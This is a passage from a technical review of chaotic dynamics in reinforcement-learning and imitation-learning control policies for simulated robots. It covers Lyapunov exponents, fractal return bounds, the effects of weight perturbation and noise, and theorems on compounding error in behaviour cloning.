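The humanoid under SAC is the clearest new case of chaos with a good score. It scored well on the walking task, yet a small error in its state grew tenfold every 12 steps. (The table omits PPO on the humanoid, because it did not learn those tasks.)

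However, a walker can evidently earn a high return without being very chaotic. PPO's standing walker had an average return of 959.2 and an exponent of 0.0084, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Dreamer V3's exponent on the same task in 2024 was 20 times as large, for a return only 14 points higher. Part of the difference in exponents may come from the newer simulator and the different method of estimation.

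The exponents may also vary a lot between experiments with the same algorithm. At SAC's 2026 rate of 0.066 per step, the 0.001-degree gap between the two tilted walkers of 2024 would have grown only 27-fold in 50 steps, to about 0.03 degrees, which would hardly show in a plot of rewards. The earlier SAC walkers were therefore probably more sensitive, at least near the start of an episode.

### Earlier measurements of learned gaits

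Before anyone calculated exponents for these policies, a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara had noticed that learned gaits wander and measured how much of the state space they cover. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) uses a finite set of cells to represent the states that a simulated biped could reach when pushed. Such a set quickly becomes unmanageable if the robot moves in many independent ways, so the group's next papers studied the dimension of the motion.

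To estimate it, Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, divided the state space into boxes of side $d$ and counted the number $N(d)$ that the robot visited. If smaller boxes increase the count as

$$N(d) \propto d^{-D},$$

then $D$ is the dimension of the motion. A smooth closed curve has $D = 1$, and a motion that gradually fills a surface has $D = 2$. Values in between are possible, and are typical of chaotic motion.

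Gillen and Byl trained ten policies each for versions of the OpenAI Gym cheetah and walker, using reward alone. They then calculated two estimates of $D$, one that tends to be too low and one that tends to be too high. These averaged 2.3 and 7.3 for the cheetah, and 2.1 and 4.6 for the walker, so the typical gait was not a clean cycle. In one run of 10,000 steps, the cheetah kept running but never returned to quite the same state, and every state fell in a separate box at a box size of 0.01.

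They then divided the return by the estimated dimension and continued training. Afterwards, 10,000 states of the cheetah fitted into five boxes, because it had learned a gait that repeated every five steps. Using the lower estimate of $D$ reduced the cheetah's average return by about 9%, from 5,469 to 4,962. Three or four of the ten walkers, depending on the estimate, stopped walking and stood still, which was an easier way to reduce the dimension. Gillen and Byl note that such a tight cycle could only occur in a simulation without noise. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), a follow-up, says that the precise periodic gaits appear "in some cases".

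In a second paper, *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020), Gillen and Byl studied a one-legged hopper under small pushes. They recorded its state at the top of each jump, applied 100 different pushes from each recorded state, and repeated this from every new state that resulted. The hopper's state has 12 numbers, but the set of states it could reach had a dimension of only 3.83, or 3.16 after training with the dimension penalty. Even when pushed, the hopper used only a small part of its state space. It was still unreliable, falling after roughly 100 jumps.

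A high dimension is weaker evidence of chaos than a positive Lyapunov exponent. A motion that combines two unrelated rhythms never repeats and fills a surface, but nearby trajectories needn't separate exponentially. Gillen and Byl's policies were linear, with each action a weighted sum of the observations, so irregular gaits don't require a neural network.

### Does the reward cause the chaos?

Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. For instance, a humanoid policy loses no reward directly if it swings the arms differently after every small disturbance. But the arms pull on the torso, so these differences can spread from the unconstrained parts of the state to the rest.

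The simple tasks, whose rewards favour holding the system at one location, seem to support this, because SAC and TD3 converged there. But Dreamer V3 had a positive exponent on all three tasks, with the same rewards. It may have had too little training, as it got one million steps and the others got five million. Its design may also explain the difference. SAC and TD3 compute an action from the current observation, while Dreamer V3 also uses a memory and a set of 32 discrete codes. A tiny change in the observation that flips one code could change the action abruptly. Young and Pugeault did not test either explanation.

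The legged tasks only partly support the idea that freedom in the reward is the main cause of chaos. If it were, the tasks whose rewards constrain least should be the most chaotic. Standing constrains less than walking or running because its reward leaves out forward speed, and under Dreamer V3 the standing walker is the most sensitive. But the 2026 results show the reverse order for SAC and PPO on the walker and for SAC on the humanoid. PPO's exponent on the walker rises from 0.008 for standing to 0.107 for running, a difference far larger than the confidence intervals. The cheetah result also fits this idea poorly, because the cheetah's reward depends only on forward speed, yet its exponent under Dreamer V3 is a quarter of the running walker's.

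The explanation also omits what would make errors grow. Errors in a part of the state that the policy ignores could just as well stay constant, as they do on average when the controller does nothing.

Contact with the ground is an obvious possible cause of chaotic behavior. The point mass and the cart-pole have little or no contact with anything, while the walker and the cheetah hit the floor at every stride, and faster gaits bring harder and more frequent impacts. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) reports a small controlled comparison on a simulated chain. When the chain's motion involved two walls, the spread of the calculated gradients (the derivatives of the outcome with respect to the inputs) increased with the length of the simulation. With one wall, there was no comparable growth. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that repeated contact is necessary for such growth or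 that a single contact is harmless.

So the simple and legged tasks differ in at least three ways: how much of the state the reward constrains, how many numbers the state contains, and how often the robot makes contact. Comparing them can't show which of these matters. Changing the reward on the same robot is a better test, and there are some results of this kind. Gillen and Byl's cheetah went from 10,000 boxes to five after a change of reward. In a second stage of training, *GIFT* replaces the task's reward with one that covers every observed dimension. This cut SAC's exponents by a factor of about eight or more on every task but did not reduce PPO's on the walker's walking task. These results don't prove that an under-specified reward causes the chaos, since a penalty on divergence could suppress chaos from any source.

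Robot arms provide a partial counterexample. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of manipulation tasks and then improved them by reinforcement learning. Although the reward depended only on success at the end of the episode, pairs of runs started from nearby states generally stayed closer together under the improved policy than under the original policy or in the demonstrations.

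Other parts of the set-up may have constrained the policy. Fitting a part into place requires a precise final position whatever the reward, and the training penalised departures from the demonstrated behaviour unless they clearly helped. Sun and Song also measured distance in features that a neural network extracts from the observations, so their measure misses any difference that those features omit. Still, a reward can evidently leave most of the trajectory unspecified without making the closed loop more sensitive.

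The most plausible explanation is that contacts and steep responses in the policy amplify small errors, and that an under-specified reward does not train the policy to remove this amplification. This would explain why policies with the same reward differ so much. It is still a conjecture, and testing it would require varying the reward, the contacts and the algorithm separately.

### How strong is the evidence?

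Three seeds are enough to show that chaos occurs, but not how common or how strong it is. The exponents reported in 2024 were positive in all 12 combinations of algorithm and legged task, which would be unlikely if chaos were rare in those tasks. The size of each exponent is much less certain. A bootstrap interval resamples the existing results, so with one average per seed it cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest of three numbers. There is a one in four chance that all three training runs fall on the same side of the true median, in which case the interval misses it.

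The do-nothing baseline is weak for the legged robots. A walker without motor commands collapses and lies on the floor, so its exponent of zero shows only that a limp body isn't chaotic. The learned policy may cause the chaos, or any vigorous legged motion might be as sensitive. A hand-designed walking controller on the same body would distinguish these explanations, but Young and Pugeault did not include one. Replaying a recorded sequence of actions without feedback would be an even easier comparison.

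Some evidence suggests that a designed controller would behave less chaotically. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018) combined a learned policy with a framework in which engineers can prove that a walking cycle is stable. The policy chose the parameters, and the biped's motion converged to a repeating cycle. The study used a different robot and did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, so it shows only that a partly learned walker can move regularly.

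The exponents may also depend on the simulator. MuJoCo treats a contact roughly as a damped spring, and *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) notes that its default setting is far softer than many real objects, including common robots. Stiffer contacts produce sharper changes in velocity and might increase the exponents, while friction and flexibility in real joints might reduce them. Comparing a simulated walk with a real one step by step can't settle this, because two correct simulations of the same walk can disagree after about 230 steps. At an exponent of 0.16 per step, that is how long a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ takes to reach order one.

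In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) later downloaded trained policies and mapped how far neighbouring starting states separate in a fixed number of steps. This is related to Young and Pugeault's measurement but does not repeat it. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already used this kind of map for vehicles steering through moving fluids. Nasir and Zenati found that a SAC policy brought the pendulum upright from every sampled starting state, which agrees with Young and Pugeault's results for simple tasks.

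On the same pendulum, a convergent policy can greatly amplify errors before the trajectories converge. The highest rate of separation that Nasir and Zenati found near the upright position was 0.72 per step over 20 steps, enough to enlarge a gap more than a million-fold. To guarantee a final difference below 0.05, they had to limit the initial difference to $3 \times 10^{-8}$. They also found that a TD3 policy for a simulated lunar lander drew many trajectories into two regions away from the landing pad, so nearby trajectories can converge without reaching the goal.

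The related paper *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024) optimises a robot's hardware and policy using the sum of its Lyapunov exponents as the measure of robustness. This sum can be negative even when the motion is chaotic, as it was for all the chaotic walkers and cheetahs of 2024, so they would have counted as robust.

Young's 2026 thesis states that learned policies "frequently" induce chaotic dynamics. The claim is fair for the simulated walker, cheetah and humanoid. Applying it to robots in general would require independent measurements and a wider range of machines, especially real ones.

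The closest hardware studies do not measure whether the closed loop is chaotic. *Koopman DCM* (Caron, 2026) used an hour of data from a real biped to learn the combinations of position and velocity in which balance errors grow fastest. This growth comes from the mechanics of balancing, and a good controller can cancel it, so its rate is not a Lyapunov exponent of the closed loop. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) linked the derivatives of a locomotion network at different points of the stride to the smoothness of motion, in simulation and on hardware, but those derivatives describe only the policy and leave out the physics. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got real four-legged robots to walk steadily with imitation-learned policies, but its analysis assumes that the expert's gait is a stable cycle.

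Measuring the Lyapunov exponent directly on a real walking robot would be difficult, because nobody can start the robot twice from states 0.0001 apart. An experimenter could instead record many strides, find pairs that began in similar states, and measure how quickly they diverged. Sensor noise and an uneven floor would also make the strides diverge, so the experiment would need a way to separate their effect from the policy's amplification of the initial difference.

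## Does sensitivity to small errors matter when the average return is good?

It depends on what the robot is for. A chaotic policy can be adequate if the task only requires a high average return. It is a problem if someone needs to know where the robot will be, or if even one bad episode is unacceptable.

### Fractal return surfaces

Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about how much a small change in the starting state can change the return. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted return from state $s$ under a fixed, deterministic policy. They assume that the states stay in a bounded region, that the physics, reward and policy all have limited steepness, and that the gap between two nearby runs never exceeds a constant times $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\delta$ is the initial gap and $\lambda$ the maximal exponent. If $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, then for starting states $s'$ close to $s$,

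$$|V(s') - V(s)| \le C\,\|s' - s\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

Mathematicians call such a function Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$. An exponent of 1 limits the slope, so halving the displacement halves the bound. An exponent below 1 allows infinitely steep slopes, and the graph of the return may then be a fractal, with new wiggles at every magnification.

The proof splits the return at step $T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{\delta}$, when the gap has grown to the size $D$ of the whole region.

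- Before $T$, the difference in reward at step $t$ is at most proportional to $\gamma^t\delta e^{\lambda t}$. Because $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, the gap grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so the last few terms dominate and the sum is proportional to $\gamma^T$.
- After $T$, the two runs may be unrelated. If rewards differ by at most $R$, the remaining terms add up to at most $R\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$.

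Both parts are proportional to $\gamma^T$, and substituting for $T$ gives $\gamma^T = (\delta/D)^{\alpha}$. If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, discounting outpaces the growth of the error from the start, so the slope is bounded.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is about 0.010 per step. Dreamer V3's walking exponent of 0.161 gives $\alpha \approx 0.06$, so halving the bound on the return difference requires a perturbation about 68,000 times smaller. Discounting halves the value of a reward every 69 steps, so the runs must separate 69 steps later, and the gap between them grows about 68,000-fold in that time. All seven of Dreamer V3's exponents from 2024 exceed the threshold. PPO's exponent for the standing walker, 0.0084, is just below it.

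The theorem gives a worst-case bound on how rough the return can be, so it doesn't show that any particular return is rough. For instance, if every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the motion is. Young and Pugeault therefore overstate the theorem when they write that the objective is a fractal whenever $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold.

The bound is nonetheless the best possible under these assumptions. Wang and colleagues show this with the earlier example, in which a number grows by a factor $\theta$ at every step until it is clipped at 1, and the cost at each step is the size of the number. With $\theta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, moving the start from exactly zero to one millionth raises the total cost from 0 to about 83, where the maximum is 100. In this example, though, the return is this rough only at zero.

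The theorem also concerns endless episodes. Wang and colleagues note that the return is smooth if the episode is finite and the physics is differentiable. But even a smooth return could have a slope as large as $e^{161}$, or about $10^{70}$, over 1,000 steps at an exponential growth rate of 0.161 per step.

Young and Pugeault took a trained SAC policy for the walking task, displaced its starting state by varying amounts in one fixed direction, and plotted the total reward against the size of the displacement. The reward varied widely and irregularly, even though the policy did well on average. A policy with a good average return can therefore still be sensitive to its starting state, though a plot of one policy and one direction can't show how common this is.

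A rough return makes testing harder. If the slope is limited, a tester can run the policy from a grid of starting states and draw conclusions about the return from states in between. For the walker, whose state has 18 numbers, halving the uncertainty in those conclusions takes $2^{18}$ (about 260,000) times as many grid points, which is already impractical. With only the Hölder bound, it takes about $10^{87}$ times as many.

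### Small changes to the network's weights

The same theorem applies, with the same exponent, to the return as a function of the policy's weights. A small change in the weights slightly changes the network's errors at every step, and a chaotic loop amplifies these differences.

To test whether the return changes smoothly with a policy's weights, Wang and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to the weights and measured how fast the variance of the return shrank as the noise shrank. For a pendulum, the variance shrank with nearly the square of the noise, as expected for a smooth function. For the acrobot, a double pendulum with a single motor, they estimated a Hölder exponent of about 0.43 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. For a one-legged hopper, they moved the weights along one line and found that the return was nearly straight with $\gamma = 0.8$ but looked completely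 irregular with $\gamma = 0.99$. These networks had random, untrained weights, so the experiments provide little evidence about good policies.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a more benign landscape. It plots the landscape around trained policies for simulated hoppers, walkers and humanoids, and describes the optima as almost spherical. This is compatible with a rough landscape if the roughness is finer than the spacing of the plotted points.

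The best evidence on trained policies comes from Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They took 600 policies from training runs of TD3, SAC and PPO, with 20 runs per algorithm and ten checkpoints per run. They made 1,000 variants of each policy, each by applying a single training update to the original, using a different random batch of data. They ran every variant from the same starting state in a deterministic simulator, so any spread in the returns came from the small differences in weights.

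Policies with the same average return after an update differed widely in how much their returns varied. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates led to unexpectedly poor returns, meaning less than half the most common return. Rahn and colleagues call the surroundings of such a policy a noisy neighbourhood. Of two SAC hoppers with similar returns, the one in a noisy neighbourhood had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to failure. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very stable.

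Rahn and colleagues also compared successful and failing versions of the same policy step by step. The two usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walker then fell, ending the episode, while the cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. So the poor returns came from rare accidents in an otherwise good gait. Rahn and colleagues did not estimate Lyapunov exponents, so it is unclear whether chaos caused the missteps. A gait that passes close to a fall at every stride could fail this way even if small errors normally die out.

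Stable and unstable policies from the same training run are often connected in weight space, with no collapse in return between them. When Rahn and colleagues averaged the weights of two policies from one run in varying proportions, the return of the resulting policies almost never collapsed, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the original two. It often collapsed when the two policies came from different runs. This suggests that a steadier version of a policy may be easy to reach, and that the last checkpoint of a run isn't necessarily the one to use.

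Sensitivity to small weight changes can still matter after a robot is deployed, because engineers sometimes continue training on the robot or round the weights to fit a smaller chip. Rahn and colleagues also suggest that a policy in a noisy neighbourhood may cope worse with the differences between simulation and reality. They did not test this, but it is plausible because weight changes and those differences both disturb the control loop slightly at every step.

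Tolerance to changed weights also depends on the training algorithm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how much a policy's weights can be randomly perturbed before the policy fails at its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the weights, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on the criterion. The tests used small control problems and grid worlds, so the ratio may not hold for legged robots.

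In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured the spread of returns after one update for five versions of PPO, with ten training runs each. One version uses a procedure from Rahn and colleagues that rejects any update that worsens the poor returns. Another has a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. The last two also penalise predicted distributions that have heavy tails (high kurtosis) or are lopsided (high skewness). The table gives the standard deviation of these returns.

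| Task | PPO | PPO, rejecting bad updates | Distributional critic | With heavy-tail penalty | With lopsidedness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The heavy-tail penalty reduced the spread by 75% on the walker while keeping a comparable return. But on HalfCheetah it increased the spread by 56%, and ordinary PPO had the smallest spread. Jabs and colleagues think the penalty helps where the critic's predictions correlate weakly with the actual returns. That correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and 0.20 to 0.50 on the other tasks, which fits their explanation, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

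### When a chaotic loop is good enough

Young and Pugeault conclude that it is impossible to guarantee worst-case performance in a chaotic control system, but this doesn't follow from sensitivity alone. The logistic map with a slightly smaller factor than before, $s_{t+1} = 3.8\,s_t(1-s_t)$, is still chaotic. The largest value it can produce is $3.8/4 = 0.95$, and the value after 0.95 is about 0.18. Once the state is between 0.18 and 0.95, it stays in that range. If the reward at each step were $s_t$ itself, we could then guarantee at least 0.18 per step, even though we couldn't forecast the state 50 steps ahead.

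A robot can similarly be chaotic within a safe set. A cart that wanders unpredictably within the middle metre of a three-metre rail never hits the ends. Proving that a robot stays within its safe set is a separate problem, and a very hard one for a walking humanoid, but a positive Lyapunov exponent doesn't rule out such a proof.

Long-run statistics can also be stable when trajectories aren't, as in the earlier logistic map example. For a robot, this holds only if nearby starting states lead to the same region of motion. If one region is walking and the other is lying on the floor, a tiny error may determine which one the robot ends up in, and an average over both won't describe its behavior in either.

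Passive walking machines, which walk down a gentle slope without motors or a controller, show that a chaotic gait can still work. On a shallow slope, a simulated two-legged machine takes identical steps. On a steeper slope, it limps, alternating long and short steps. When the slope is slightly steeper than that, its steps vary chaotically, but it keeps walking.

Katie Byl and Russ Tedrake proposed judging walkers on rough ground by the expected time until they fall. They call walking metastable if it can continue for a very long time but random disturbances will eventually cause a fall. If the risk of falling settles at a constant $p$ per step, the expected number of steps before a fall is about $1/p$. Gillen and Byl's hopper, which fell after roughly 100 jumps, had a risk of about 1% per jump, which gave it about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 jumps. A chaotic walker with a one-in-a-million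 risk of falling per step would be far more useful than a perfectly regular one with a 1% risk.

Sensitive states can even be desirable. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated robots for being in states where small errors would grow quickly if the policy did not react. With no other reward, the robots learned to swing up and balance pendulums with up to three links, because upright is the most unstable position that they can still control. Adding this reward to one for forward speed also helped a two-legged walker run upright, with its torso at 1.19 metres. When rewarded for forward speed alone, it scooted along the ground with its torso at 0.46 metres.

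This doesn't mean that a chaotic closed loop is desirable. Shah and colleagues calculated how errors grow when the policy doesn't react to them, and a policy that balances a pendulum cancels this growth. They also had to add friction to some joints because the robots otherwise earned the reward by spinning or thrashing.

### Does noise make the return smooth again?

Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that chaos is less of an obstacle for algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns. They compare distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Let $Z(s,a)$ be the distribution of returns after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their theorem is

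$$W_1\big(Z(s_1,a),\,Z(s_2,a)\big) \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\|s_1 - s_2\|.$$

The constant $K_R$ limits how steeply the reward changes with the state. $K_P$ limits how far apart the next-state distributions can be, relative to the distance between the current states. The theorem requires $\gamma K_P < 1$.

For comparison, the bound on the return difference between two individual runs of $T$ steps is $K_R\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma K_f)^t$ times the initial gap, where $K_f$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch a gap. If $K_R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every step stretches the gap by a factor of $e^{0.161} \approx 1.17$, the multiplier after 100 steps is about 23 million. With $K_P = 1$, the distributional bound has a multiplier of 100.

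However, the theorem doesn't apply to the simulated walkers discussed so far. In a deterministic system that the policy observes fully, each "distribution" of the next state is a single point, so $K_P = K_f$, and the condition fails under chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the condition also fails at a boundary between two long-run outcomes. They argue that real systems usually satisfy the condition because of sensor noise, random exploration and other disturbances.

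That argument fails if the next state is the deterministic one plus random noise with the same distribution everywhere. The two next-state distributions then have the same shape and differ only by a shift, and the Wasserstein distance between them is exactly the size of that shift. $K_P$ is therefore the same as without noise, however strong the noise is. The proof is also incomplete because it compares the two next states as if the policy took the same action in both.

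Even where the theorem holds, it gives no reason to prefer distributions to averages, because if the distribution changes smoothly with the state, so does its mean. Rudd-Jones and colleagues make the same point, and attribute the advantage of distributions to a better-behaved training objective.

Noise smooths the *average* return. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the state in every direction at each step, the expected return from a state is an average over many nearby next states. Averaging a function this way limits its slope to $R/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, however rough the function was before, where $R$ is the difference between its highest and lowest values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $R$ is at most 100. If $\sigma = 0.01$ and the first step multiplies the gap between two states by 1.17, an error of 0.0001 in the starting state changes the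 expected later reward by less than 0.5 out of 100. Without noise, reducing the error from 1 to 0.0001 only lowers the Hölder bound to 56% of its original value.

The fractal result is consistent with stable statistics because it concerns a single deterministic run, while the smooth result concerns an average over many noisy runs. Each noisy run is still at least as hard to forecast as it would be without the noise.

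*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) uses the same kind of smoothing to explain why reinforcement learning can work on chaotic systems. During training, algorithms such as PPO add Gaussian noise to the actions, which blurs the return as a function of the action. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a ripple of wavelength $\ell$ by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\ell^2}$. Ripples as short as $\sigma$ practically vanish, while those ten times as long keep 82% of their height. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) had already found in experiments that more random policies have a smoother objective.

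Blurring can also remove the solution. Wang and colleagues trained a hopper to stand, using four noise levels. Training was stable with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. It was unstable with 0.005, which left the landscape too rough, and with 5. A simulated drone with two propellers was harder, because it flips unless both produce equal thrust. Even when training started from the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered. The drone's return has a spike even though the drone isn't chaotic, so a spike doesn't always indicate chaos.

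The noise smooths the return only while it is present. Engineers commonly switch it off before using the policy, and the deterministic loop may then be just as sensitive to small errors as it was without the noise. This is not inevitable, though, because in noiseless tests of the hopper the return was fractal around the untrained policy but smooth around the trained one.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested their idea on four small chaotic problems with six random seeds each. They compared DQN, which learns the average return of each action, with QR-DQN, which learns 201 quantiles of the return distribution, and with PPO. QR-DQN was only marginally or inconsistently better than DQN in the two problems where the algorithm had to hold a chaotic map at a fixed point. It had a clearer advantage in the other two, where the algorithm steered a weak swimmer through a chaotic flow that it could not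 stabilize. But PPO, which does not learn the return distribution, needed about a fifth of the training time and had the highest return in every problem except one of the maps.

None of these problems involves a robot body. The closest practical success that Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite is a controller, trained with QR-DQN, that steers stratospheric balloons by changing altitude to catch different winds. The results of Jabs and colleagues give reason for caution with legged robots, because on the walker a distributional critic without a penalty increased the spread of returns after an update by more than half.

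### Where a good average is not enough

The two views disagree most clearly about tasks that need exact positions. A humanoid climbing a ladder has to put its foot on the next rung, and knowing the distribution of its foot positions over the next hour doesn't help with that. If the reward scored foot placement, misplaced feet would lower the return. The Control Suite's walking reward ignores where the feet go, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

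Sensitivity to small errors matters more when people are nearby, even if the robot does its job. If a fence encloses everything a robot arm can reach, the arm's exact path doesn't matter and chaotic motion is harmless. Without the fence, a person who hands the arm a tool relies on it to move roughly as it did last time. The set of safe states then depends on where the person is, and it may be too small to contain the variation in the arm's motion.

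Average return is least useful for judging failures that can't be undone. A robot that falls once in 1,000 hours may have an excellent return, but a fleet of 500 such robots has a fall every two hours. The chaotic walker with the lower risk of falling is still the better choice, and predictability matters mainly because it determines how much warning there is before a fall. In the earlier example, Dreamer V3's walker gave about 1.4 seconds. The useful warning may be even shorter, because Rahn and colleagues' failing walkers moved much like the successful ones until just before they fell. A robot might have time to brace or lower itself, but a supervisor would not have time to clear the area.

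## Do policies learned from demonstrations have the same problem?

Yes, a policy learned from demonstrations can match the expert almost perfectly on recorded data and still amplify tiny errors until the robot fails. Behaviour cloning is in one respect more vulnerable to this than reinforcement learning, because it never runs the policy in closed loop during training. Its loss therefore doesn't penalise a policy whose errors grow from step to step.

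### Compounding error

Suppose a cloned policy pushes the cart slightly too hard. The pole then leans a little further than it did in any demonstration. Because the policy wasn't trained on that state, its next push is likely to be further off. Researchers call this compounding error.

When actions are discrete, such as chess moves, the damage grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, as Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and each step is worth at most 1. The chance of any mistake is at most $H\epsilon$, and a mistake loses at most $H$ in total, so the expected loss is at most $\epsilon H^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and 100 steps, the expected loss is at most 0.1 out of 100.

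The argument works only if the learner is exactly right most of the time, which is impossible with continuous actions. A policy that pushes with 3.2001 newtons instead of 3.2 is wrong at every step, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a version of this for functions of limited slope, where $n$ noise-free examples can bring the error down to about $1/n$ but the chance of an exactly correct answer can still be zero.

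A system with one number shows how small errors then become large ones:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t.$$

When $u = 0$, $x$ halves at every step. Suppose the expert applies $u = 0$ near $x = 0$, and the demonstrations stay within 0.001 of zero. A learned policy $u = 0.6x$ matches these data closely, with an action error of at most 0.0006. But its closed loop is $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$, which multiplies any deviation by about 13,800 in 100 steps. A displacement of 0.0001 grows to 1.4, whereas the expert's policy would shrink it almost to zero.

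The system was stable both on its own and under the expert's control, so the instability comes entirely from the learner's feedback. The training loss measures the size of the action error on the expert's states, but stability depends on how fast that error changes as the state moves away from them, which the demonstrations barely constrain.

### Exponential growth that no learning algorithm can avoid

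Choosing the flattest policy that fits the data would work in this example, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no such rule works in general, even under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the system and the expert are deterministic and smooth, and that both the uncontrolled system and the expert's closed loop are incrementally stable, so any two trajectories converge. The learner receives $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, but it doesn't know the equations of motion and can't try out its policy or consult the expert. It must return a "simple" policy, whose action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise with the same distribution in every state.

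They construct families of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small order $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every learning algorithm, at least one problem in the family makes the expected error of the running policy at least

$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits the slope of the policy and $M$ limits how sharply it curves. The factor $1.05^H$ doubles about every 14 steps, and reaches 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The second term caps the growth, and steeper or more sharply curved policies have a lower cap. The bound covers behaviour cloning and every other method that uses only recorded demonstrations, including those that also know the reward.

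The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has a state $(x, y)$ and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With the construction's adjustable parameter set to 1/4, and a prime for the value at the next step, they are

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y + v,$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = 0.5y + v.$$

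Both systems return to zero without any control. System A does so only because a positive $x$ lowers $y$, and a lower $y$ pulls $x$ back down. The demonstrations start with $x = 0$, and in both systems the expert then sets $u = -0.375y$ and $v = 0$. This keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ halves, so the recordings are the same.

A learner that imitates the expert must also cancel the term $0.375y$, which removes the stabilising link in system A. Only its response to $x$ is still free, so its policy has the form $u = ax - 0.375y$. Each step then multiplies a small error in $x$ by $1.25 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.9375$ in system B. The error shrinks in A only if $a$ is between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$, and in B only if $a$ is between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$, so no value of $a$ works for both. With the best compromise, $a \approx -0.16$, errors grow by 9% per step in either system.

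The full construction also produces the initial error. Half the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert follows a function too complicated to determine exactly from $n$ demonstrations, and the learner's mistake there displaces $x$.

A policy that does nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A learner that knew the equations of motion could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the true system. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such pairs of systems occur in real tasks.

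If the system is unstable without control, the result is much harsher. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow as $2^H\epsilon_n$ until it reaches a constant, even if the learner may use abrupt, random or history-dependent policies. At that rate an error of one millionth reaches order one in 20 steps. (The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, and the number required grows with the logarithm of $H$.)

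The remaining remedy is to use different data. They also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's loop is stable and the demonstrated states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin set. The running policy's error is then at most proportional to $H$ times its error on the expert's states. In the one-number example, demonstrations ranging from $-1$ to $1$ would have revealed the wrong slope through action errors of up to 0.6.

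When the uncontrolled system is stable, a more complex policy can also help. Suppose that $x' = \pm 1.5x + u$ and the learner doesn't know the sign. This system is unstable, but it has only one dimension, so the harsher theorem doesn't apply. A policy that alternates between $u = -1.5x$ and $u = 1.5x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps and keeps it there. If the policy instead chooses between the two by coin toss, the probability that $x$ has not reached zero halves at every step.

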